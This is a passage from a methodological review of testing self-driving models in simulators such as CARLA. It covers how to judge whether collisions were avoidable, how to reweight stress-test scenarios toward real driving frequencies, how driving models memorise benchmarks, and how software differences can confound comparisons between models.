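where v is the car's speed, a is an assumed maximum braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared, and 1.5 metres is a margin. At 50 km/h, d_stop is about 16 metres. They ran CARLA's built-in autopilot in two set-ups that differed in the car's speed policy. By this rule, 40 per cent of the collisions were avoidable in one and 80 per cent in the other. In the first set-up, then, three out of five recorded failures say little about how well the autopilot drives.

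The rule can wrongly label collisions as avoidable or unavoidable. Read literally, it labels a collision avoidable when a child runs out one second before impact, because the road was still clear a second earlier. It does the same when another vehicle hits a car from behind at a red light, if the car had 2 metres free in front. A car that speeds into a closing gap may have no escape in the last two seconds, so the rule would label that collision unavoidable, although slowing down five seconds earlier would have prevented it. Ghazal and colleagues describe their constants as heuristic and the result as weak evidence that a failure exposes a correctable fault.

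*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* treats a collision as avoidable only if the car's sensors detected the object for long enough beforehand. The sensors need only detect the object, not identify it, so a system that fails to recognise a cyclist in plain view is still at fault. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead uses a skilled and attentive human as the standard, and reports that the estimated share of preventable collisions "strongly depends" on which model of a human driver the researchers choose.

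Nguyen and colleagues did not count collisions in which an obstacle suddenly appeared inside the car's safety zone or another road user ran into the car's side or rear. They counted repeated contact with the same obstacle at the same place as one collision. They then compared AVASTRA with a version that placed obstacles at random distances. AVASTRA averaged 18.9 counted collisions and 2.2 excluded ones, while the random version averaged 9.0 and 4.4.

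Both exclusions can hide faults, though. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, and excluding that collision would remove the evidence of the fault. The safety zone is also a problem if it follows the safety distance defined elsewhere in the paper, which for a stationary obstacle is v²/12 + 5 metres, or 13 metres at 36 km/h and 38 metres at 72 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the car hits them, the collision would then count as a failure at 36 km/h but not at 72 km/h, which favours models that drive faster.

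### Formal validity rules in Dynasto

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, wrote their definition of a fair collision in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. They trained an adversary, a second car that learns to provoke crashes, on a two-lane highway in a simple two-dimensional simulator. A program then checks the record of each collision against three rules, and discards the collision as invalid if any of these things happened at any point before it:

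- The adversary cut in at an unsafe distance.
- The adversary braked in front of the tested car at an unsafe distance.
- The adversary accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane.

For cars in the same lane, with equal braking rates, the safe distance is

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f τ + d_min

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a is 5 metres per second squared, τ is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and d_min is 5 metres. If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h, the first term vanishes and the safe distance is 10 metres. With a reaction time of one second, closer to a human driver's, it would be 30 metres. A "valid" failure in Dynasto is therefore one that a very quick machine should have avoided, and many human drivers would have crashed too. AVASTRA's formula has no reaction time at all and gives 5 metres for the same two cars, so a cut-in at 7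 metres is unsafe by one standard and acceptable by the other.

The third rule looks too broad as printed. Suppose the adversary accelerates behind the tested car, overtakes it, pulls in at a safe distance and brakes gently, and the tested car drives into it. The rule classes this collision as invalid because of the earlier acceleration, even though the tested car was at fault. This may rarely have mattered in training, where the adversary started in front.

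Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios that they had labelled by hand. This is much better than no check, but agreement with those scenarios is not an independent test, because they were used to set the rules. Even if the rules classified 50 new scenarios correctly, their error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6 per cent.

The rules changed both what the adversary learned and which failures the researchers counted. An adversary rewarded for every collision found fewer valid failures than a genetic search that fixed its moves in advance. An adversary rewarded only for valid collisions found more than either, and the full method, which also searched over starting positions and speeds, found the most. Humeniuk and colleagues watched examples from the resulting groups of failures and traced them to unsafe driving by the tested car, such as changing lanes into a neighbouring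 car. The rules cover only two cars on a highway and would need extending for a junction with cyclists.

### Reference drivers and geometric proof

Another way to check whether a scenario is fair is to have a competent driver try it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used the same kind of scripted expert as Bulat and colleagues. The expert succeeded on 95.3 per cent of routes with unfamiliar obstacles or behaviour, which is good evidence that most of them can be driven.

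The evidence is much weaker when the expert fails. The expert that Bulat and colleagues tested hit the vending machine every time, so a check based on it alone would have labelled all those scenarios impassable. Yet HiP-AD, one of the learned drivers, passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs. The expert follows a script that shifts its route sideways to avoid obstacles, so its failure doesn't show that the road is too narrow.

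The success of an expert reference driver can also be misleading. If the driver reads true positions from the simulator, it will brake for a pedestrian hidden from every camera by a parked van. Its success shows that a scenario is fair to A and B only if it has roughly the same view of the road as they do.

When obstacles are stationary, geometry can show whether a free path exists without needing a driver to attempt it. Bulat and colleagues labelled corridors this way for their warehouse robot. They divided the space into one-centimetre cells at every height, shrank the free area by the robot's width at that height, and searched for a connected path that was free at all heights at once. They left a gap unlabelled if its width was too close to the robot's for the grid to decide. A path on a grid doesn't prove that a car can follow it, because a car cannot turn on the spot or stop instantly.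 For moving traffic, the calculation must include time as well as space.

### Simulator faults and arbitrary thresholds

Sometimes a recorded failure is caused by the simulator or its connection to the driving system, not by the driving system itself. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a study of automatic bug-finding, traced the misbehaviour it recorded to 34 bugs, of which three were in the CARLA simulator and the rest in the two driving systems under test. *LawBreaker* (2022), which searches for violations of traffic law, lists delay between the simulator and the driving system as one source of false alarms, and notes that a problem it discovers may still be due to the simulator.

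The most direct check is to replay a sample of failures and watch them. A reviewer will notice at once if a car fell through the road or a parked van jumped sideways. A delayed message isn't visible in the replay, so the reviewer also needs the log of when each sensor reading arrived and when each command took effect. A and B had only 26 collisions between them, so a reviewer can check all of their failures this way.

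Replay does not help when the threshold for failure is arbitrary, because the doubt is about the threshold and not the recording. In *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021) called a run unsafe if the car went more than 2 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues set the threshold at about 1 metre, so a car that drifted 1.5 metres would pass in one study and fail in the other. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide starts to cross the marking when it is 0.85 metres off centre, and at 2 metres its midpoint has already left the lane. Researchers can derive a threshold from measurements like these, and then report how a comparison between A and B changes when they move it. If A leads at 0.85 metres and B leads at 2, they should report both results.

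### Failures the oracle misses

Reviewing only recorded failures would miss real failures that were recorded as passes. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *ICSFuzz* that CARLA's collision detector ignores some real contacts, including one in which a car struck a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over. They found such cases by computing whether the boxes enclosing the two objects overlapped and comparing the result with the detector's report. This check takes little enough computation to run on every pass. It cannot replace the detector, because a box around a bicycle includes a lot of empty space and can overlap another box without any contact, but somebody should watch each run where the check and the detector disagree.

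Other failures go unrecorded because nobody wrote a rule for them. In *DriveFuzz*, the collision check contributed to finding 76 per cent of the bugs, so a study that counted only collisions would have missed about a quarter. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of lane-keeping tests that passed because the car stayed in its lane. In one, the car drove through a red light, and in the other it ignored a speed bump at 50 km/h and headed for solid posts.

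They add that it was unclear whether the light had turned red before or after the car read the scene. A rule based on a single instant cannot distinguish these cases, because doing so requires data from the seconds before the car reached the line.

### Human judgement of simulated tests

The same study tested how well the lane-keeping verdict matches what people consider safe. Fifty participants watched a self-driving car in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. After a warm-up, they saw one test without obstacles and one with them, and rated each from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In an additional CARLA version, they could control the car's speed with a keyboard.

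Participants rated runs that passed as safer than runs that failed, so the verdict does track human judgement to some extent. But it has only two values, and the ratings varied within each:

- When the car left its lane, obstacles made the ratings significantly lower. When it stayed in its lane, they made no significant difference.
- The headset made runs seem slightly less safe, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16).
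- Participants felt safer when they could control the speed (p = 0.013), although obstacles still lowered the ratings in those runs (p = 0.026).

Birchler and colleagues also sorted comments about realism. The most comments were about the look of objects and surroundings, with 32 favourable and 14 unfavourable. Comments on the placement and number of objects in traffic were more often negative, with 14 negative and 11 positive. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the simulations 17 per cent more realistic than older participants did.

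These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the Wilcoxon rank-sum test assumes independent ratings and the same people rated many runs. Participants may also have felt safer in the keyboard runs because these came late in a fixed sequence, after they had got used to the simulator, or because they had slowed the car down. Human raters would provide a better check on an oracle if they all saw the same recordings, from the same viewpoint and without controls.

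Raw agreement between raters and oracle can look better than it is when failures are rare. Suppose the oracle fails 10 of 100 runs and a rater also fails 10, but they agree on only five. They still give the same verdict on 90 runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

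### Excluding runs without favouring a model

Suppose a review finds that 4 of B's 16 collisions were unavoidable and none of A's were. Excluding those 4 leaves 10 collisions for A and 12 for B. If the models were equally good and their outcomes independent, about three in four studies would show a gap of two or more, so the remaining difference is very weak evidence that A is better.

But A drove the same four scenarios without a collision, which suggests that B's collisions were avoidable. The researchers need to know why the runs differed. If a randomly controlled van hit B while B was waiting at a light, but did not hit A, excluding the collision is justified. If B had braked so sharply that the van could not stop, B helped cause the collision, and it should count. A collision should also count if it was unavoidable in the last two seconds only because B had been driving too fast.

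Judgements like these leave plenty of room for bias. Imagine a different review, in which four of each model's collisions were truly unavoidable. The result depends on whose collisions the researchers bother to examine:

| Collisions reviewed | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Only A's | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Only B's | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 12 | 6 |

A team can end up in the second or third row without cheating. If it built A, it will look harder at A's crashes and find excuses for some of them. The team therefore has to write down the rule, including all its constants, before anyone sees the results. Reviewers should then apply the rule to recordings in random order with the model's name removed, preferably with two reviewers judging each recording separately. They may still recognize a model by its distinctive driving style, so the rule should leave as little as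 possible to their judgment.

The rule should also depend on facts that the tested model cannot influence. When Bulat and colleagues judged whether a gap in oncoming traffic was usable, they read each recording only up to the moment the tested car entered the oncoming lane, so the car's later behaviour could not affect the label. They listed the scenario with the colliding oncoming cars in a register of defects, together with the evidence, and removed the scenario from every agent's score, because dropping it only for agents that did badly would have biased the comparison.

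*WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, follows a similar principle. It never excludes a route because of how a model drove, and a run that ends early in a collision or a blockage keeps its penalised score. Of 228 planned routes, 211 had valid results for all four methods when the evaluation closed. The other 17 are worth checking, because if one method's software tended to crash on the hardest routes, leaving those routes out would make that method look better than it is. For A and B, it is safest to report the counts before exclusion (10 and 16) and after it (10 and 12), with the reason for each of the four removals.

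## Choosing scenarios and systems that allow generalisation

Suppose all 26 collisions by A and B are genuine, and half of the 100 scenarios took place in fog. The collisions might divide like this:

| Model | Fog (50 scenarios) | Clear weather (50 scenarios) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 16 |

A has the lower total only because the researchers put fog in half of the scenarios. If fog makes up 2 per cent of real driving, A's expected failure rate is 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.16, or about 15.8 per cent. B's is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 2.6 per cent. A would have the lower rate only if fog made up more than 35 per cent of driving.

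A result generalises only over what the researchers sampled, and this applies to maps, other road users and systems under test as much as to weather. For example, a study that runs 100 scenarios in one simulated town has sampled only one town, so its results may not hold in others.

### Three kinds of scenario set

An operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs where the system will be used. It differs from an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which developers intend the system to work, because a design domain can include fog without giving its frequency. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define a system's failure rate as the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile. Other ways of choosing scenarios support other conclusions:

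| Scenario set | How researchers choose the scenarios | Example of a conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the operational profile | At random, in proportion to real frequency | A fails in about 16 per cent of the situations it will meet |
| Stress set | Deliberately, to include difficult conditions | A fails less often than B in fog |
| Output of a test generator | By searching for failures | A can fail in this particular way |

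The 100 scenarios given to A and B are a stress set. They allow a comparison of A and B in fog even if we don't know how common fog is, but the totals of 10 and 16 apply to conditions in which half of all driving is foggy.

The mix of scenarios affects the measured failure rate even when nobody set out to make a test difficult. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at turns, found that straight road made up 80 to 94 per cent of the kilometres driven in its main tests, but that the models failed 1.4 to 7.4 times as often per kilometre in turns as on straight road. If turns make up a tenth of real kilometres and a model fails five times as often in them, a test set in which turns make up half the kilometres will roughly double the model's apparent failure rate.

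### Reweighting a stress set

The fog calculation is an example of a general formula:

θ = Σ wᵢ θᵢ

Here θ is the overall failure rate, wᵢ is the share of real driving in category i, and θᵢ is the failure rate within that category. Researchers can use this formula to estimate θ from a stress set, but the estimate can be wrong for several reasons.

The result may depend on very few failures. B's 2.6 per cent comes mostly from one collision in clear weather. With no such collision the figure would have been 0.6 per cent, and with two, 4.5 per cent.

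The scenarios within a category may also be atypical. If the clear-weather scenarios all featured pedestrians running into the road, 16 per cent is not A's failure rate in clear weather, and adjusting the weight for fog will not correct the error. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore requires both how often each type of scenario occurs and how likely each specific version is within its type.

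Some categories may be missing. If snow makes up 3 per cent of driving and nobody simulated it, the true rate could be up to 3 percentage points higher than the part the researchers measured.

Finally, the weights may be wrong. They change with roadworks and new roads, and they depend on whether driving is measured in hours or kilometres. Drivers slow down in fog, so fog accounts for a larger share of hours than of kilometres. The frequencies of combinations of conditions are even harder to estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes driving by five factors with two values each, such as day or night and light or heavy traffic. These give 32 combinations, so 100 scenarios would provide about three for each.

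They measure how far a scenario set departs from the profile by the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ − wᵢ|

where sᵢ is the share of the test set in category i. D runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Because researchers know the real frequencies only from limited observations, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report D as a range.

In the fog example D is 0.48, but the error in the unweighted failure rate also depends on how much the model's failure rate varies between categories. The error due to the mix is at most D times the difference between the highest and lowest category rates, which is about 6 percentage points for A (0.48 × 12) and about 13 for B (0.48 × 28). A model that failed equally often in every category would have the same rate under any mix.

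### Importance sampling

When crashes are rare, drawing scenarios in their real proportions wastes most of the simulation time. In importance sampling, researchers draw dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xⱼ) p(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)

Here n is the number of runs, I(xⱼ) is 1 if the system failed in scenario xⱼ and 0 otherwise, p is the scenario's probability in real driving, and q is its probability in the test. If the scenarios for A and B had been drawn at random with fog and clear weather equally likely, each failure in fog would count as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a failure and each failure in clear weather as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The results would still be 15.8 and 2.6 per cent.

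*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used an adaptive version, which learns where failures lie as it samples, to estimate the accident probability of Comma AI's commercial driving system, OpenPilot, under a distribution of ordinary traffic.

Both probabilities, p and q, have to be accurate. Researchers usually estimate p from large recordings of everyday driving, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*. They know q if they designed the random draw. A genetic search that builds each batch from the last has no simple q, so they cannot use its output directly in the formula.

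The sampled scenarios must also include every kind of failure often enough. Suppose pedestrians step out from behind a van in one real scenario in 100 but only one test scenario in 1,000. Each failure in these scenarios then counts ten times, to correct for the undersampling. A study of 500 runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including no such scenario, and its estimate would then omit this danger.

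### What generated failures show

A genuine failure from a test generator proves that the system can fail. The number of failures doesn't measure how often it will, because the generator searches for failures and often keeps searching near the ones it has found. For example, AVASTRA's lead over random placement compares two ways of placing obstacles, so it isn't evidence of how often the tested car would crash in a city.

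The importance of a failure found in simulation depends on how often it would occur in real operation. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) contrasts a system that misses the car ahead with one that misses a zebra on a zebra crossing. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

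A method that finds more faults does not necessarily make a system safer. Zhao and colleagues show this with a fault that occurs in only one type of scenario. Suppose there are 20 types and the testers divide 100 runs equally, so the faulty type gets five. If that type makes up 0.1 per cent of real driving, 100 randomly sampled scenarios would probably miss it, so equal division is more likely to find the fault. If it makes up 30 per cent, random sampling would give it about 30 runs and is more likely to find the fault.

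High coverage does not establish a failure rate. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) generates tests intended to cover every combination of a chosen number of discrete settings, such as every pairing of road width and car colour, and to leave no large region of continuous settings, such as fog density, untested. This is a sensible way to look for unexpected failures, but a combination that occurs daily counts as much towards coverage as one that occurs once a century. If the tests find no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero, and how high it could be depends on the number and choice of runs.

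Generated scenarios can also distort a comparison between systems. If researchers search for scenarios in which system A crashes and then run system B on the same ones, A's failure rate is close to 100 per cent because the scenarios were chosen to make it crash. B will probably look better even if it is no safer.

### Fail2Drive and memorised benchmarks

Driving models can do well on a benchmark by learning its recurring details. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that studies using CARLA typically test models on the kinds of scenario they were trained on. Fail2Drive was designed to measure the effect of this overlap, using 100 pairs of short routes that average 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other keeps the same road, starting positions and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the cones from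 a roadworks site.

Seven learned models each drove the routes with three evaluation seeds. Their success rates fell by 22.8 per cent on average. This is a relative drop, and in absolute terms the average fall was about 15 percentage points. Four of the seven show why both versions matter:

| Model | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
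| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

PlanT 2.0 led on the familiar routes but fell behind TF++ on the changed ones. Orion had the smallest relative drop of the seven models, yet succeeded less often than the other three on the changed routes. A model can show a small drop simply because it performed poorly to begin with.

The best evidence of memorisation comes from changing a scenario without changing the correct manoeuvre. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so it can't have trouble seeing them. At a roadworks site with the usual cones, it scored 100 (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate). When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, the score fell to 0. The model had apparently learned to go round an arrangement of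 cones rather than an obstacle.

Other drops are harder to interpret. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, the models had to stop and wait, which the standard training data rarely demonstrates. A failure there shows a missing skill rather than reliance on a memorised detail. The scripted expert succeeded almost as often on the changed routes as on the familiar ones, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios. Its similar success rates are therefore weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard for a learned driver.

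Fail2Drive is a set of stress tests, and its average drop of 22.8 per cent depends on the mix of changes it includes, so the figure is not a forecast of how much worse the models would do on real roads. Among the four models that did well on familiar routes, the combined score fell by an average of 54 per cent when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, but by only 7 per cent when pedestrians, vehicles or signs looked different. The models coped best with objects they should have ignored.

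### Synthetic collisions and Californian crash reports

DeepScenario is a public set of simulated scenarios whose creators searched for ways to make Apollo, Baidu's driving stack, crash on a map of San Francisco. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compares 1,049 DeepScenario collisions with 282 reports that companies testing self-driving cars had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The comparison covers weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

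| Share of collisions | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| With unusual road conditions | 3.2% | 0% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario's creators had used sun and rain equally, and day and night equally, so the even splits reflect their choices.

Song and colleagues then turned each collision into a list of numbers and measured the distances between them. Removing duplicates left 24 kinds of synthetic collision and 40 kinds of real collision. Seventeen of the synthetic kinds exactly matched a real one. The average distance from a synthetic collision to the nearest real one was 0.17, compared with 0.68 from a real collision to the nearest other real one. They concluded that the synthetic collisions resembled real ones, although their frequencies differed.

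The distances are weaker evidence than they look. Because duplicates were removed, a real collision can never be at distance zero from another real one, but a synthetic collision can be at distance zero from a real one, so the comparison favours the synthetic set. The 24 kinds are all the combinations of DeepScenario's two weathers, two light levels and six collision types. Collisions that match exactly therefore share the same weather, light, road and type of impact, but may differ in how fast the cars were going or what manoeuvre led to the crash. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few attributes and that the two sets involve different driving systems.

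Crash reports alone don't show which conditions are dangerous. In 2023 it rained on 18.6 per cent of days in San Francisco, but only 5 per cent of the reported collisions happened in rain. The companies may have tested little in rain, and rainy days also have dry hours, so these figures don't show that rain is safer.

Song and colleagues recommend that crash reports include how much test driving took place in each condition. For simulation, they recommend adding conditions such as snow, ice and roadworks, checking that the simulator reproduces their effects, and using several simulators. DeepScenario's first author told them that its simulator did not support snow or roadworks, so the simulator's limits explain some of the missing conditions. Song and colleagues also suggest field-testing new kinds of simulated collision.

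They also recommend letting the distribution of real critical scenarios guide the synthetic one. This could make a stress set more realistic, but the set still wouldn't be a sample from the operational profile, because crash records over-represent the situations in which other systems crashed and leave out those they handled safely.

### Other road users

Simulated traffic is often a narrow sample of how real road users behave. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real drives, other cars can either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists never react to the tested car, because their behaviour is hard to model (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). A good nuPlan score is therefore no evidence that a car can negotiate a crossing with a hesitant pedestrian.

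The choice of traffic can change a comparison between systems. *CaRL* (2025) reports that one learned planner scored 90 with recorded traffic and 83 with traffic that reacted according to a simple rule. The paper's own planner scored 91.3 and 90.6, so its lead grew from about one point to nearly eight. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a network trained on real drives. With the same planner driving, the tested car's collision rate fell from 2.33 to 1.45 per cent. Testing with only one kind of traffic would not have shown how much the results depended on it.

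### Choosing the systems under test

Researchers often want to draw conclusions about a class of systems, for example that one test generator finds faults in self-driving cars better than another. If they compare two generators on a single lane-keeping network, they have a sample of one system, however many scenarios they run. One generator may do better just because it suits that network's particular weakness. Similarly, OpenPilot's accident probability applies to one version of OpenPilot under one description of traffic.

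The systems that are easiest to obtain may not resemble those in use. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers at ten self-driving companies and surveyed 100 more. All ten interviewees and 69 per cent of those surveyed worked on stacks with several modules, while most published test methods were designed for end-to-end models. The balance may have shifted since 2022, but a generator that causes a steering network to fail by altering images might still find no failures in a stack that also uses laser scans.

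A model's training data also limits the claims its test results can support. A model tested in the town where it was trained may have learned that town's junctions, so its score supports a claim about that town only. Changing the map is not enough if the scenario types and objects stay the same, so researchers should report separately which maps, scenario types and objects they kept out of training. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects, but allow pretraining on large, general image and text datasets.

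Results about particular models can also go out of date quickly. In the results Gerstenecker and colleagues published in April 2026, the best learned model succeeded on 61 per cent of the changed routes. By August, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) described a model that slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads where SimLingo often drove on. In November, *ROSE-Drive* (2026) listed 75 per cent for BridgeDrive alone and 94 per cent for BridgeDrive with additional software revised over several stages. Anyone relying on the higher figure should check whether those revisions drew on failures in Fail2Drive's own scenarios.

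A newer model's higher score does not carry over to every other test. BridgeDrive did better on the changed routes than all seven original learned models, but when Bulat and colleagues closed a corridor with parked cars, it hit the cars every time. Researchers can keep their work useful for longer by releasing the scenarios and code so that others can test newer models. Findings about a measure, such as that a driving score can reward ramming an obstacle, also tend to stay relevant after the models used to discover them are outdated.

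### Stating the population a claim covers

Researchers can work out the scope of a claim before they run anything, and revise it when they have the results.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the systems, the situations and the place. "A is safer than B" names no situations and no place.
2. List what the study samples: scenarios, maps, weather, other road users and systems. For each, give the number and say whether the researchers drew them at random, picked them by hand or searched for failures.
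3. Remove every word that goes beyond the list. One simulated town does not support "urban driving", and one network does not support "driving models".
4. Decide whether the sentence states a rate, a comparison under stress or the existence of a failure, and check that the scenario set supports that kind of statement.
5. For a rate, give the source, date and unit of the operational profile. Report the failures in each category too, so that readers elsewhere can apply their own weights.
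6. Name the changes that would require a new test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats the failure rate as open to change after a thorough retraining of a learned component, a new software architecture or a move to another country.

For A and B, the result might read: "In one simulated town with scripted traffic, the tested version of A collided in 4 per cent of foggy scenarios and 16 per cent of clear ones. The tested version of B collided in 30 per cent of foggy scenarios and 2 per cent of clear ones. If these scenarios are typical of driving in each kind of weather, and fog makes up 2 per cent of driving, we estimate that B has the lower overall failure rate in this simulator."

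## Keeping the comparison fair

Testing a driving model in a simulator requires other software: a machine-learning library to run the network, a bridge to carry messages between the network and the simulator, and a recorder to log collisions. If models A and B come from different research groups, each probably comes with its own versions of this software. If A then has 10 collisions and B has 16, the software differences could account for some or all of the gap.

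A company choosing between two finished products can compare them as delivered, because the surrounding software is part of what it would buy. But anyone who claims that one product's network is safer than the other's has to keep the rest of the system the same, or show that the differences didn't affect the result.

### Libraries, training data and tuning

The same trained network can give different answers in different machine-learning libraries. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) describes an image that one network put in category 0 under TensorFlow and category 8 under CNTK. The two versions differed only slightly after the first activation layer, but such differences can grow in deeper layers. The libraries have changed since 2019, and the example involves classifying images rather than driving, but researchers can easily check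 for the problem by feeding the same recorded images to both versions of a driving network and comparing the steering angles. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) required the outputs of its 23 models to agree across libraries to within 0.0001 before using the models.

Training data can have a much larger effect. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, trained TF++ on drives by a scripted expert called PDM-Lite. By default, the expert slowed for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked cars. The team changed the expert to brake later and harder, when the pedestrian was in plain view. Networks trained on the new drives hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert itself hit pedestrians at the same rate as before.

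TF++ later succeeded on 67 per cent of the routes in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, while the next best model succeeded on 33 per cent. But the earlier models had learned from a different expert, which Zimmerlin and colleagues say explains part of TF++'s lead. Even two models described as "trained for Bench2Drive" may have learned from different data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), for example, collected a new training set because the benchmark's own had known labelling bugs.

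Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) argued in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that nobody could tell why scores on CARLA were rising, because each new system changed many things at once. They took one network and changed only the form of its route instructions. It completed 56 per cent of the route on average when given commands such as "turn right", and 84 per cent when given points about 30 metres apart in the centre of the lane. The points helped because the network steered back towards the next one whenever it had drifted. Researchers who introduced a new network and switched to these points at the same time could easily have credited the network with all 28 percentage points.

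Tuning is harder to see because researchers rarely report how much they did. Zimmerlin and colleagues raised TF++'s driving score from 82 to 85 by removing a weighting that earlier versions used in training. People who work on their own model for months find settings like this, but they often run the rival model with its defaults.

### Bridges and sensors

A bridge passes the state of the simulated world to the driving system in that system's own format and translates the system's commands back. *CARLA-Autoware-Bridge* (Kaljavesi, Kerbl and colleagues, 2024) provides one for the Autoware stack because many researchers struggle to connect a modular stack to a simulator. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the researchers connected CARLA's own autopilot directly to the simulator but had to write a bridge for Apollo and Autoware. The three systems also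 needed maps in three different formats. If Apollo drives worse than CARLA's autopilot in such a test, the reason might be a delay in the bridge or an error in the converted map.

The code that calls the model can also differ between drivers. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) compares a new driver with an older one, LMDrive, using identical simulator settings, scenarios and controller parameters. But the public LMDrive code calls its model only on every other simulator step and repeats the previous command in between. The two drivers therefore differ in the frequency of their decisions as well as the quality.

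One model may lack the sensors that a scenario requires. TF++ often failed to give way to ambulances coming up from behind, because it had no rear camera and could not distinguish an ambulance from a van by laser scan alone. No change to the network would have helped. By contrast, doubling the forward range of its laser scanner to 64 metres raised the driving score only from 85 to 86.

When the models being compared differ in setup, the interpretation of the result depends on which model the difference favours. *DriveWLA* (2026) compared a new model that used one front camera with models that used three or four. The difference in cameras is unlikely to explain a win by the new model, but it could explain a loss, so a loss would be weak evidence about its network.

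### Whether the simulator waits

In synchronous mode, the simulator waits after each step until the driving system responds. A model can take two seconds to decide without penalty, because no simulated time passes. In asynchronous mode, the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) notes that the CARLA Leaderboard, the framework behind most published CARLA scores, has run synchronously since its first version.

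*DriveWLA* tested one model on the same 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recorded drives, both with the simulator waiting for each decision and without. A decision took about 1.7 seconds, including rendering. Without waiting, the overall score fell from 41.5 to 29.4, but the score for avoiding collisions rose from 65.8 to 73.3, probably because the car covered less of each route (43 per cent instead of 55) and so met fewer hazards. Comparing only the collision scores would have made slow reactions look safer.

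*SWIFT* (2026) gives a finer picture. Its authors kept one network fixed on Bench2Drive and delayed its commands by a set amount:

| Delay | Driving score | Successful runs (of 660) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

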